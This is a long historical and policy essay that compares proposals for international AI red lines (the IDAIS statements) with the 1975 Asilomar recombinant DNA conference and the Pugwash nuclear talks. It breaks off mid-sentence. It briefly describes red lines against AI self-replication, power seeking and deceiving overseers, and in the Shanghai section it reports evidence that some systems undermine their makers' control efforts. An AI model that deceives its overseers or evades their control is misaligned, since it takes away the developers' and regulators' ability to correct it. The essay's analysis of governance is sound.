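# Asilomar, Pugwash and the case for AI red lines set by scientists

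## Who compares AI red lines to Asilomar and Pugwash, and what they claim

An AI red line is an absolute limit on what an AI system may do or what developers may build it to do. Since 2023, several groups of AI scientists have asked governments to agree on such limits internationally. The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, for instance, want an agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines". People who think this can work often point to Asilomar and Pugwash, two earlier cases in which scientists took the lead on a danger that had come out of their own field.

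In February 1975, a group of mostly biologists met at the Asilomar conference in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The year before, leading researchers had asked their colleagues to agree to a temporary halt on certain experiments. After the meeting, most of the work could resume under safety precautions.

The other is Pugwash. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. Two years later, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The meetings continued for decades as the Pugwash Conferences, which received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. They are a well-known example of Track II dialogue, or unofficial talks between well-connected private citizens of rival states.

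### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest counterpart to Pugwash in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first meeting in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which organises the series. In 2024 the forum was still a project of FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research. The forum reports taking no money from corporate AI labs.

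Meetings like these are now common enough that IAPS, a think tank, has published a guide for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues*. It focuses on events that include participants from both American and Chinese institutions, and on catastrophic risks from highly advanced "misaligned" systems, which pursue something other than what their makers intended. IDAIS has met five times, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

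| Meeting | Date and place | Hosts and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023, Ditchley Park | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation |
| Beijing | March 2024, Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI |
| Venice | September 2024, Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
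| London | April 2026, Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement, four of them with posts in China. They wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives, and independent audits of the developers of the most capable models. They also asked for red lines, with any system that crossed one shut down immediately, along with all its copies. Developers would have to satisfy regulators that their systems would not cross these lines, before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training too. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's release *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the statement and a comment from Russell that developers who fail to demonstrate safety "cannot build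 or deploy their systems. Full stop."

The Oxford signatories did not name any particular line. That came five months later, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the product of the Beijing meeting. It contains five, which the signatories called a non-exhaustive list:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must not have the ability to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
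- Power seeking: a system must not act to increase its own power and influence "unduly".
- Assisting weapon development: a system must not "substantially" add to anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: a system must not have the ability to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
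- Deception: a system must not have the ability to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross any of the other four lines.

The red line on power seeking concerns conduct, so an observer could in principle check it by watching what a system does. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern ability, so a system would breach them by being capable of the act, even if it never did it. This makes them stricter and harder to test. The deception line presumably exists because a system that can hide its abilities defeats the tests for the other lines. The signatories also set no threshold for "unduly", "substantially" or "consistently", so what the lines prohibit depends partly on how those words are read.

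They recognized the problem and wrote that methods for making the lines testable should exist before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing them. They put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Their enforcement plan began with national registration of large models and training runs. National regulators would then adopt requirements aligned with a global standard, and access to world markets would depend on passing an international audit against that standard. As at Oxford, they called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

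IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, proposed that developers demonstrate to their national authority that their systems would not cross red lines such as those on the Beijing list. It also proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be getting close to a line. Limited testing would be enough below a threshold, but above it the developer would submit a safety case, a reasoned demonstration that the design carries a low probability of harm, as engineers already do in other safety-critical industries. An international body would bring the national authorities together and ensure that each adopted a minimum set of precautions. The signatories also wanted independent funds for research on how states could verify claims about AI systems made by developers or other states.

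The Shanghai meeting took place on the sidelines of the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event. It focused on deception, which the participants now treated as observable. They cited evidence that some existing systems can undermine their makers' efforts to control them and tend to do so. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in *Special Edition* that the resulting "Shanghai Consensus" called for red lines and for research on systems that are safe by design. The signatories wanted the red lines to be global and verifiable, with an international body to coordinate standards.

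The London statement shifts the main focus to people misusing AI and does not contain the words "red line". Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in full. The signatories predicted that within a year non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They asked governments and developers to set capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". For biology, they proposed graded oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and mandatory screening by DNA synthesis firms. They mentioned loss of control over AI systems only as a later danger, for which the cyber problem should serve as a warning.

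In 2024 the Beijing signatories wanted tests and rules in place before AI systems came near the red lines. In 2026 they wrote that some frontier systems could already carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and that some damage was now likely because "preparation has lagged". Most of the margin they had hoped to keep was gone, though whether any system has crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks depends on how one reads "autonomously" and "serious".

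### Who draws the comparison, and in what words

The call for an AI Pugwash is slightly older than IDAIS. In the summer of 2023, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé wrote in *AI's Pugwash Moment* that "the world needs a new Pugwash Movement, this time focused on artificial intelligence". Slaughter is a former head of policy planning at the US State Department, and Chehadé used to run ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses. They recalled the 22 scientists from ten countries who met in 1957, but they wanted a broader gathering that included philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians. They also wanted it to do a different job. Scores of AI frameworks already existed, so the new movement would mainly connect people, agree on the necessary measures and get them implemented. They also thought that networks of experts would not be enough, and that governing AI would still require a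 multilateral institution with the power to make and carry out decisions.

IDAIS itself appeals to history in a single passage of the Beijing statement. The signatories wrote that in "the depths of the Cold War", "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert ...", and that humanity needs to coordinate again. The passage does not name Pugwash, and it credits governments as well as scientists, which makes it more careful than some of the claims others have made on IDAIS's behalf.

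The fullest of these comparisons is Nathan Gardels's essay *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, written for Noema magazine just after the Venice meeting. Gardels opens with the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and credits Pugwash with influencing both the treaties that limited nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defences, and the bans on chemical and biological weapons. He then presents IDAIS as "a similarly urgent exchange across divides". He argues that money and national rivalry have put AI development into the hands of the least cautious, and that only "a group of disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside can correct this.

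Two things count against taking the essay as an outside judgement. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting. And the scientists are not all disinterested: Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, a head of research at ByteDance, signed at Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed at Venice. (Gardels also places the first meeting at Bletchley Park. It was at Ditchley Park, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, one of the partners, reported at the time; Bletchley Park was the site of the British government's AI Safety Summit a little later.)

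Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, make a narrower comparison. Their paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, deals only with military systems and mentions Pugwash in one sentence, as a famous example of scientists "doing their part" to reduce nuclear arms. It focuses on the scientists' task of working out how to verify an agreement. Nuclear inspectors had physical quantities to measure. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, they measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Nobody can yet take a comparable measurement of an AI model.

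Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that the nuclear analogy has limits. Drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, they note that governments built the bomb while private companies are building AI, that AI is digital and needs less conspicuous infrastructure, and that it changes faster than diplomats negotiate. They concede that the time for AI arms control "may not be now", and look in the meantime to confidence-building measures, in which states share information without accepting limits. They add a discouraging precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention, for which decades of negotiation have produced no formal verification system.

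The comparison with Asilomar reached a general audience in October 2026, when some leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Nick Fountain (2026) of NPR, the US public radio network, asked whether AI leaders could follow the geneticists' example. He described the difficulty as a collective action problem in which "no one wants to slow down unless everyone does." A day later, Here & Now took up the same theme in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (KASU, 2026).

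### Three claims in one comparison

Asilomar and Pugwash tend to be cited together as proof that scientists can rein in a dangerous technology. This argument combines three claims: that scientists from rival states can agree on what is too dangerous, that researchers will hold back voluntarily, and that governments will act once the scientists have spoken. Any of these could be true without the others, and the two precedents do not support them equally.

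Pugwash is the precedent for agreement between rivals, but the case for red lines almost doesn't need it, because IDAIS has produced five joint statements during open rivalry between the United States and China. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) reported that the philosopher Toby Ord, who attended the Beijing meeting, described "remarkable agreement" on the red lines. That agreement is real, but it is among people who came to a meeting on AI safety. Some of the sharpest disputes about AI risk are between scientists on the same side of the US-China rivalry. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, declined to join them in signing an open letter on containing AI systems in October 2026, and attributes recent security incidents to engineering failures, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international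 body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

The biologists' pause is the precedent for voluntary restraint. Pugwash offers little precedent for it, since its scientists met to discuss weapons that governments already had. In the IDAIS statements, the signatories ask states to compel developers and never promise to stop any work of their own. Even employees of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have sought government help rather than a voluntary pause. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them wrote that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone, which is Fountain's collective action problem, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI research.

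The claim about governments matters most, because red lines like Beijing's have little effect unless someone enforces them. Gardels's list of treaties and the Beijing statement's sentence about the Cold War are both meant to support this claim. Fujimoto and Benz suggest a possible mechanism, the epistemic community, a network of experts who share knowledge, standards of proof and aims, and who may also include diplomats and military strategists. Such a network can prepare the terms of an agreement before politicians want one, but it cannot make them want it. In AI, it has to persuade companies as well as states.

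### How far IDAIS has reached

Nearly everything public about IDAIS's influence comes from its organisers and participants. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented the red lines after the Beijing meeting to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the developer 01.AI, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The organisers describe similar meetings with officials and executives after Shanghai. The audience at Venice included former heads of state, among them Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. These accounts show that the scientists had access to officials and executives, but an official can express enthusiasm at a meeting without committing to anything, and there is no Chinese account of the conversations to compare with FAR.AI's.

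Zhang made the largest claim in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), where he called IDAIS's results "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, in forming policies and regulations. Zhang is one of the four founders and gave no example of such a policy or regulation, so his remark is weak evidence of influence and needs following up.

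Better evidence of a channel into the Chinese state comes from outside the series. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that focuses on catastrophic AI risk, lists Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi among the leaders of China's own AI safety institute, founded in 2025. All three have signed IDAIS statements. People who helped to write those statements now hold positions from which they can press for what the statements propose, but they may not owe those positions to IDAIS, since all three were prominent in Chinese science or policy beforehand.

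The organisers have offered much less evidence that anyone has adopted an actual red line. FAR.AI named no government or developer in its two 2024 releases that had written one of the Beijing lines into its own rules. A matching rule would not prove influence, because a company that restricts help with biological weapons may have reached that policy on its own, and the Venice signatories themselves described their framework as building on voluntary commitments that developers had already made. The London signatories' demand for a legal compact is easier to compare with events. Five months after they made it, six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. Reuters reported that its measures are voluntary and have no formal means of enforcement.

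## What the 1975 Asilomar conference shows about scientists regulating themselves

The biologists' voluntary pause began in July 1974, and by all accounts everyone kept to it. But it lasted only about seven months, and the rules that replaced it came from the government agency that paid for most of the research.

### From one laboratory's decision to a general pause

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg's group at Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals, into the gut bacterium E. coli. They would first join the viral DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. When Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz explained the plan at a summer course that June, her instructor, Robert Pollack, objected that E. coli carrying tumour genes could endanger the public (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's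 Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg's group made the hybrid DNA in a test tube in October, but that winter Berg decided not to put it into any living cell.

In January 1973 Berg convened a first meeting at Asilomar on the hazards of working with tumour viruses. Francis Black of Yale argued against more caution there, saying that even five or ten deaths "might be a small price" for the lives that cancer research would save. Berg then tested his own staff for antibodies to SV40. Yi reports that all of them had been exposed to the virus, though none had fallen ill.

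Other laboratories carried on. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, got bacteria to copy recombinant plasmids that carried antibiotic resistance. Boyer announced the result that summer at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, where the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. By then some of the researchers requesting plasmids were planning the same tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled in Time's *Doomsday*. His laboratory had lost its lead because of his restraint, the technique had spread anyway, and Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors of gene cloning.

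The committee therefore asked everyone to stop together. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), called on scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1: making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to produce toxins, where the strain did not already have it. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
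- Type 2: joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as plasmids or the DNA of other viruses.

The committee asked scientists to weigh carefully any plans to join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial plasmids, but not to stop such work. Boyer, Cohen and John Morrow, a student of Berg's, had already done this with frog genes in 1973, which raised hopes of using bacteria to make drugs such as insulin. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study of the whole episode, found that the committee limited its list partly to make it easier for others to accept.

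The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who agreed to pause knew roughly when scientists would revisit the question.

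### The February 1975 conference

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) gives the attendance as 150, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and four attorneys. The organisers chose most of the scientists for their work in the field, so most of the people judging the risks stood to gain if the research went ahead. Critics later complained that experts in public health and the environment were missing.

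One of the most effective speakers was Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had written to Berg to ask for a place on the programme. On the last night he explained what could happen to scientists and their institutions if recombinant DNA research harmed someone. According to Grace, the talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day.

The organisers did not expect a consensus and had planned to issue the recommendations as their own, without a vote. The participants insisted on voting, and supported the document overwhelmingly. James Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against it, although Watson and Cohen had both signed the letter calling for the pause. Cohen later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak and that "a steam roller had taken over". The organisers also edited the text after the vote and declined to publish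 one working group's dissent at length. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky suggests they feared any sign of disagreement would lead outsiders to take control.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. It defined four levels of risk and a further class of experiments that nobody should yet do: those involving DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, toxin genes, or cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. This class is the closest the Asilomar documents come to red lines, but it was provisional. The statement ruled the experiments out "at this time", given the containment then available.

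### How NIH matched containment to risk

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They gave each permitted experiment with E. coli two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the bacteria (Singer, 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*).

The laboratory ratings ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant standard microbiological practice. A P3 laboratory had lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flowed inwards, and a P4 laboratory had airlocks and required staff to shower before leaving. The biological ratings ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the ordinary laboratory strain, K-12, which does not usually establish itself in the human gut. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacteria or the plasmid genetically and show in laboratory tests that the inserted DNA would rarely survive outside. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies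 and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the limit as one surviving bacterium in 100 million. At that rate, an accident that released ten billion bacteria would leave about a hundred survivors. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm the EK2 result in animals.

NIH put the cloning of random fragments of primate DNA, such as monkey DNA, in the strictest group of permitted experiments, because primate genes might work in human bodies and the tissue might contain hidden viruses. Researchers could use EK3 bacteria in a P3 laboratory, or EK2 bacteria, which were less thoroughly tested, in a more secure P4 laboratory. As of January 1977, nobody had submitted an EK3 system for certification, so researchers needed a P4 laboratory. Few of these existed, which meant hardly anyone could do the experiments, although they were legal.

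| Source of the random DNA fragments | Laboratory | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | P3 | EK3 |
| Primates (alternative) | P4 | EK2 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |

Researchers could use less strict containment if they knew more about the DNA they were working with. For example, a researcher who purified a fragment of bird DNA to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes could drop one level of either physical containment in the laboratory or biological containment in the bacteria.

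NIH's rules were considerably stricter than the ones the scientists had recommended at Asilomar. Its advisory committee had received many letters about an earlier draft, and most critics thought the draft too lax. NIH then loosened the rules as researchers gained experience and nothing serious went wrong. By 1995 Berg and Singer could write that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught some of them. The safeguards may not deserve much credit for this safety record. Grace found that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their makers had believed, and that the dangers had turned out to be close to non-existent.

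### How voluntary the restraint was

The voluntary pause of 1974 shows that social pressure among researchers can hold back work they badly want to do. Nobody enforced it, many scientists resented it, and Grace found no violations. But it was a fairly easy test of restraint, because it was brief and covered only some experiments. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that the small size of the field helped, and that fiercer competition and commercial pressure would make a similar consensus harder today.

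NIH could enforce the guidelines because it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could end a grant if the researcher broke the rules. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that the original version bound only research that NIH supported. Companies could therefore have ignored it, but David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed. Grace adds that firms had strong incentives to comply and more money than universities to spend on safety. But researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Yi cites this as a sign of how weakly the rules worked once commercial competition had begun.

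Scientists also had reason to fear that someone else would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, imposed its own ban on some of the research in 1976 and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Members of Congress proposed national controls, but none became law. Scientists' good behaviour may have helped persuade Congress to leave the matter to NIH. Berg believes another reason was that interest in a ban faded once people saw the commercial prospects.

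### What the organisers kept off the agenda

Baltimore told the opening session that the conference would not discuss biological weapons or the use of the technique to alter human genes. Critics have objected to these exclusions ever since, and the exclusion of weapons is the more serious of the two.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, contrast Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the treaty, which states made. That July a lawyer for the US arms control agency confirmed to Baltimore that the ban covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty but was expanding a secret weapons programme, whose scientists later engineered antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The signatories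 of the 1974 letter had wanted to defer this kind of experiment. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

A discussion at Asilomar would probably not have stopped the Soviet weapons programme, since a treaty did not. The Soviet case shows that a norm among scientists can do little about a state that works in secret, and that a treaty without inspections may do no better. One of the conference's working groups did recommend an international ban on military uses. Even so, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* describes the weapons threat as one of the most significant but under-studied aspects of the meeting.

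The conference also left out commercial uses, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In *Genetic Alchemy*, his 1982 history of the controversy, Krimsky argued that the participants looked mainly at the hazards of experiments they wanted to do themselves, and so ignored commercial uses and possible misuse.

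*Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* recounts how the public often saw the new research as a step towards redesigning human beings, while the scientists organising the conference were talking about escaped bacteria. Mertz, whose experiment had started the argument, thought society should decide whether a discovery was to its benefit, and she gave up recombinant DNA work.

J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, two scholars of science and democracy, take the criticism further. They object to what came to be seen as the lesson of Asilomar, that scientists should decide which risks of a new technology deserve attention and lawmakers should wait for their judgment. If the public joins the discussion only after experts have defined the problem, it can do little but defer to them.

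Berg and Baltimore reply that the meeting succeeded because they restricted it to scientific questions. Berg told Grace that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare, and that it seemed better to deal with the immediate problem than to take on every ethical dilemma at once. He also valued the journalists' presence, which kept the conference from looking like a secret meeting whose conclusions "everybody had to live with". In February 1976, before NIH settled the rules, its director took advice from consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, and heard from members of the public.

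Berg's reply convincingly explains how 150 people reached a result in four days. He also concedes part of the critics' case, because he and Baltimore agree that the format is a poor fit for disputes that are not mainly scientific, such as the one over stem cells. AI red lines raise both kinds of question. Experts can test whether a system can copy itself, but they have no special authority to decide what counts as "undue" power for a system to seek.

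### What Grace's case study found

Grace wrote her case study for MIRI, which wanted to check the standard story that scientists spotted the dangers of a new technology early and acted to reduce them. She interviewed Berg and Baltimore, among others, and confirmed much of that story. The scientists raised the alarm themselves and acted before anyone was hurt.

Grace found less support for the rest of the story. The scientists were responding to experiments they could already do, and she found little sign that they had prepared for anything fifteen or more years away. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists of 1975 should have known that the risk was small. Grace also could not tell whether the scientists would have shut down a large part of their field if it had looked dangerous, given how much they wanted to continue and to avoid outside regulation. Berg, Watson and Singer all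 noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe while worrying about everyone else's.

Grace found this somewhat encouraging for AI, because Asilomar shows that respected scientists can take a speculative risk seriously and that informal pressure can produce a pause. But she thought the comparison was weak because AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk and the dangers seemed far off. Both differences have narrowed since 2015. Leading AI scientists convened IDAIS, and its London signatories treated AI-driven cyberattacks as a near-term danger. Her doubt about whether researchers would stop a whole field remains, because the history of recombinant DNA offers no test of it.

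### From recombinant DNA to gene editing

Biologists returned several times to the Asilomar model, in which experts meet by invitation, treat the risks as technical, and issue rules or principles before governments act. At a 25th-anniversary reunion in 2000, many participants doubted that the model would still work. Too many biologists had ties to companies by then, and the disputes were more about ethics than laboratory safety.

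Scientists tried to regulate themselves again with gene editing, which allows researchers to change DNA at a chosen place. In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held an international summit in Washington, chaired by David Baltimore. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to make heritable changes in human patients until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

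In 1974 a single well-equipped laboratory could also have broken the pause, but none did. By 2018 the tools had spread much further. A summit statement could not stop a researcher willing to work largely in secret, and it was the state that punished him.

The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 responded to some of the old criticism by inviting people from many more disciplines and making biological weapons one of the main topics.

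### Where AI differs

The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 were doing the experiments themselves, so they could begin by stopping their own. Most of the professors who sign AI statements cannot stop a company's training run. Frontier AI belongs to competing companies, and none of them depends on a single public funder that could cut off its money for breaking a rule, as the NIH could in biology. Strong commercial competition also came before the rules in AI, rather than after them as it did in biology.

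AI is also a much larger field. Asilomar brought together 150 people, about a ninth of the number who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A third of them came from abroad, but they did not have to reconcile two rival powers racing to lead the field. Britain drew up its own guidelines, which Singer judged similar to the American ones.

Containment may be the hardest part of the Asilomar approach to apply to AI. NIH could require researchers to use bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, but a stolen copy of an AI model works as well as the original.

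Recombinant DNA work soon became so easy that, as Berg put it, it could be a high school experiment. By contrast, few organisations can afford the computing power to train the most capable AI models, so the developers who would have to comply with limits are easier to find. But the power to hold them back lies with their managers and with governments rather than with scientists as a profession.

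## What the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash contributed to nuclear arms control

Unlike the biologists of 1974, the Pugwash scientists could only try to change what governments wanted or thought possible. Some of their ideas reached treaty negotiators, but nobody has shown that a treaty depended on them.

### The Manifesto of 1955

Bertrand Russell read the Manifesto aloud in London on 9 July 1955, a few months after Einstein's death. According to Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, nine of the eleven signatories had won Nobel Prizes, and only one, the physicist Leopold Infeld of Poland, came from the Eastern bloc. Another signatory, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a communist who helped shape the text with Russell, a firm anti-communist.

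The hydrogen bomb was the immediate cause of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. In March 1954 the United States tested one at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that was more than a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. The fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The signatories argued that a nuclear war could end the human race, whichever side started it. They thought agreements to limit the weapons might be useful, but expected governments to break them once a war began. They therefore saw giving up war itself as the only real safety (Spaulding, 2025, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*). They asked governments to find "peaceful means" of settling their disputes, and scientists to "assemble in conference" to discuss the danger.

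The Russell-Einstein Manifesto called for abolishing war, a far more ambitious goal than setting a red line. Its signatories considered limited agreements inadequate, and the treaties that people now credit to Pugwash are agreements of that kind.

### The first meeting

Russell first planned a conference in New Delhi, but the Suez crisis of 1956 prevented it. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, then paid for the scientists to meet at his house in Pugwash in July 1957. Russell sent a recorded message instead of attending, according to McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference*.

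Accounts differ on how many people came. Kraft and Sachse count 22 scientists, as does British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*. Only 20 people from ten countries signed the closing document, Pugwash's *Statement of International Meeting* (1957): six Americans, three Japanese, three Soviets, two Britons and one person each from Australia, Austria, Canada, China, France and Poland. Not everyone who came signed it. In a letter reproduced in *Anne Eaton on 1957 Conference*, the hostess counted four Soviet visitors, but only three Soviets signed. Some historians count 23 people, apparently because they include participants who were not scientists. The usual figure of 22 is therefore reasonable for the scientists who attended.

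A small Continuing Committee soon took charge of the conferences and decided whom to invite. Participants came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves", as the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who ran the organisation for many years, put it. They could not reveal outside the room who had said what. The committee also set aside small rooms for unplanned private conversations.

Participants thought that small meetings worked better. In 1962 there were two conferences in England, a small one in Cambridge on disarmament and a large, formal one in London. Dyson (1962) reports in *Pugwash 1962* that people who attended both agreed that the Cambridge meeting was much more useful.

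### How private talks could influence governments

In principle, scientists could influence governments in three steps. They could explore a compromise in private without committing anyone to it. They could work out together what was technically possible, such as how small an explosion a seismometer could detect, even while they disagreed about policy. Many of them advised officials at home and could then pass on the results. Pugwash claimed in 1995 that its insights "tend to penetrate quickly to the appropriate levels of official policy-making" (quoted in Gottstein and Matz, 2007, *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*).

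Pugwash scientists' access to their governments differed between the Soviet Union and the West. Soviet authorities chose their delegates for political reliability, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. Western scientists could criticise their governments freely but often struggled to get a hearing. Officials suspected Pugwash of being a communist front, and its American members had trouble raising money. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength", in which scientists in the centralised Soviet system had less freedom to dissent but easier access to the people in power.

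State control is therefore evidence both for and against Pugwash's influence. A Soviet delegate could deliver an argument to the Kremlin, but an agreement with him might only have shown what the Kremlin already wanted. Kraft and Sachse found constant national posturing at the meetings.

Western governments became more interested in Pugwash after its 1960 conference in Moscow. People close to them began to attend, including Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser. This gave Pugwash better access to those governments, but it also let them use the meetings to test their own ideas.

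Historians have trouble tracing Pugwash's influence because its leaders preferred to talk in person or by telephone to keep sensitive matters off paper, and because many official nuclear records remain secret. Kraft and Sachse suggest that Pugwash's survival is itself a sign that it was useful. That is fair, but governments can find a channel useful for years without changing their policies because of it.

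### Unmanned seismic stations and the 1963 test ban

A ban on nuclear tests required a way to detect cheating. Underground tests were the hardest to police because their seismic signals can resemble those of earthquakes. American negotiators wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders feared the inspectors would spy.

The governments had already turned to scientists. According to an article in Physics Today, President Eisenhower refused to hold political talks until experts had agreed on a monitoring system, while the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that experts could not solve political problems. Khrushchev gave way, and government-appointed experts from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to study detection methods.

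To get around the dispute over inspections, Soviet and American scientists at the London Pugwash conference in September 1962 proposed that each country accept sealed, unmanned seismic stations on its territory. A foreign power could then check the recordings from these stations, soon called "black boxes", without keeping its own staff there.

The idea reached the negotiators within months. Early in 1963 the Federation of American Scientists reported that Khrushchev had proposed black boxes and that the Soviet Union favoured them as a way out of the impasse. American officials were more cautious and saw them as an addition to inspections. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that the Soviet negotiator handed over a list of 73 permanent seismic stations in his country and that the American read out suggestions for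 automatic stations in the United States.

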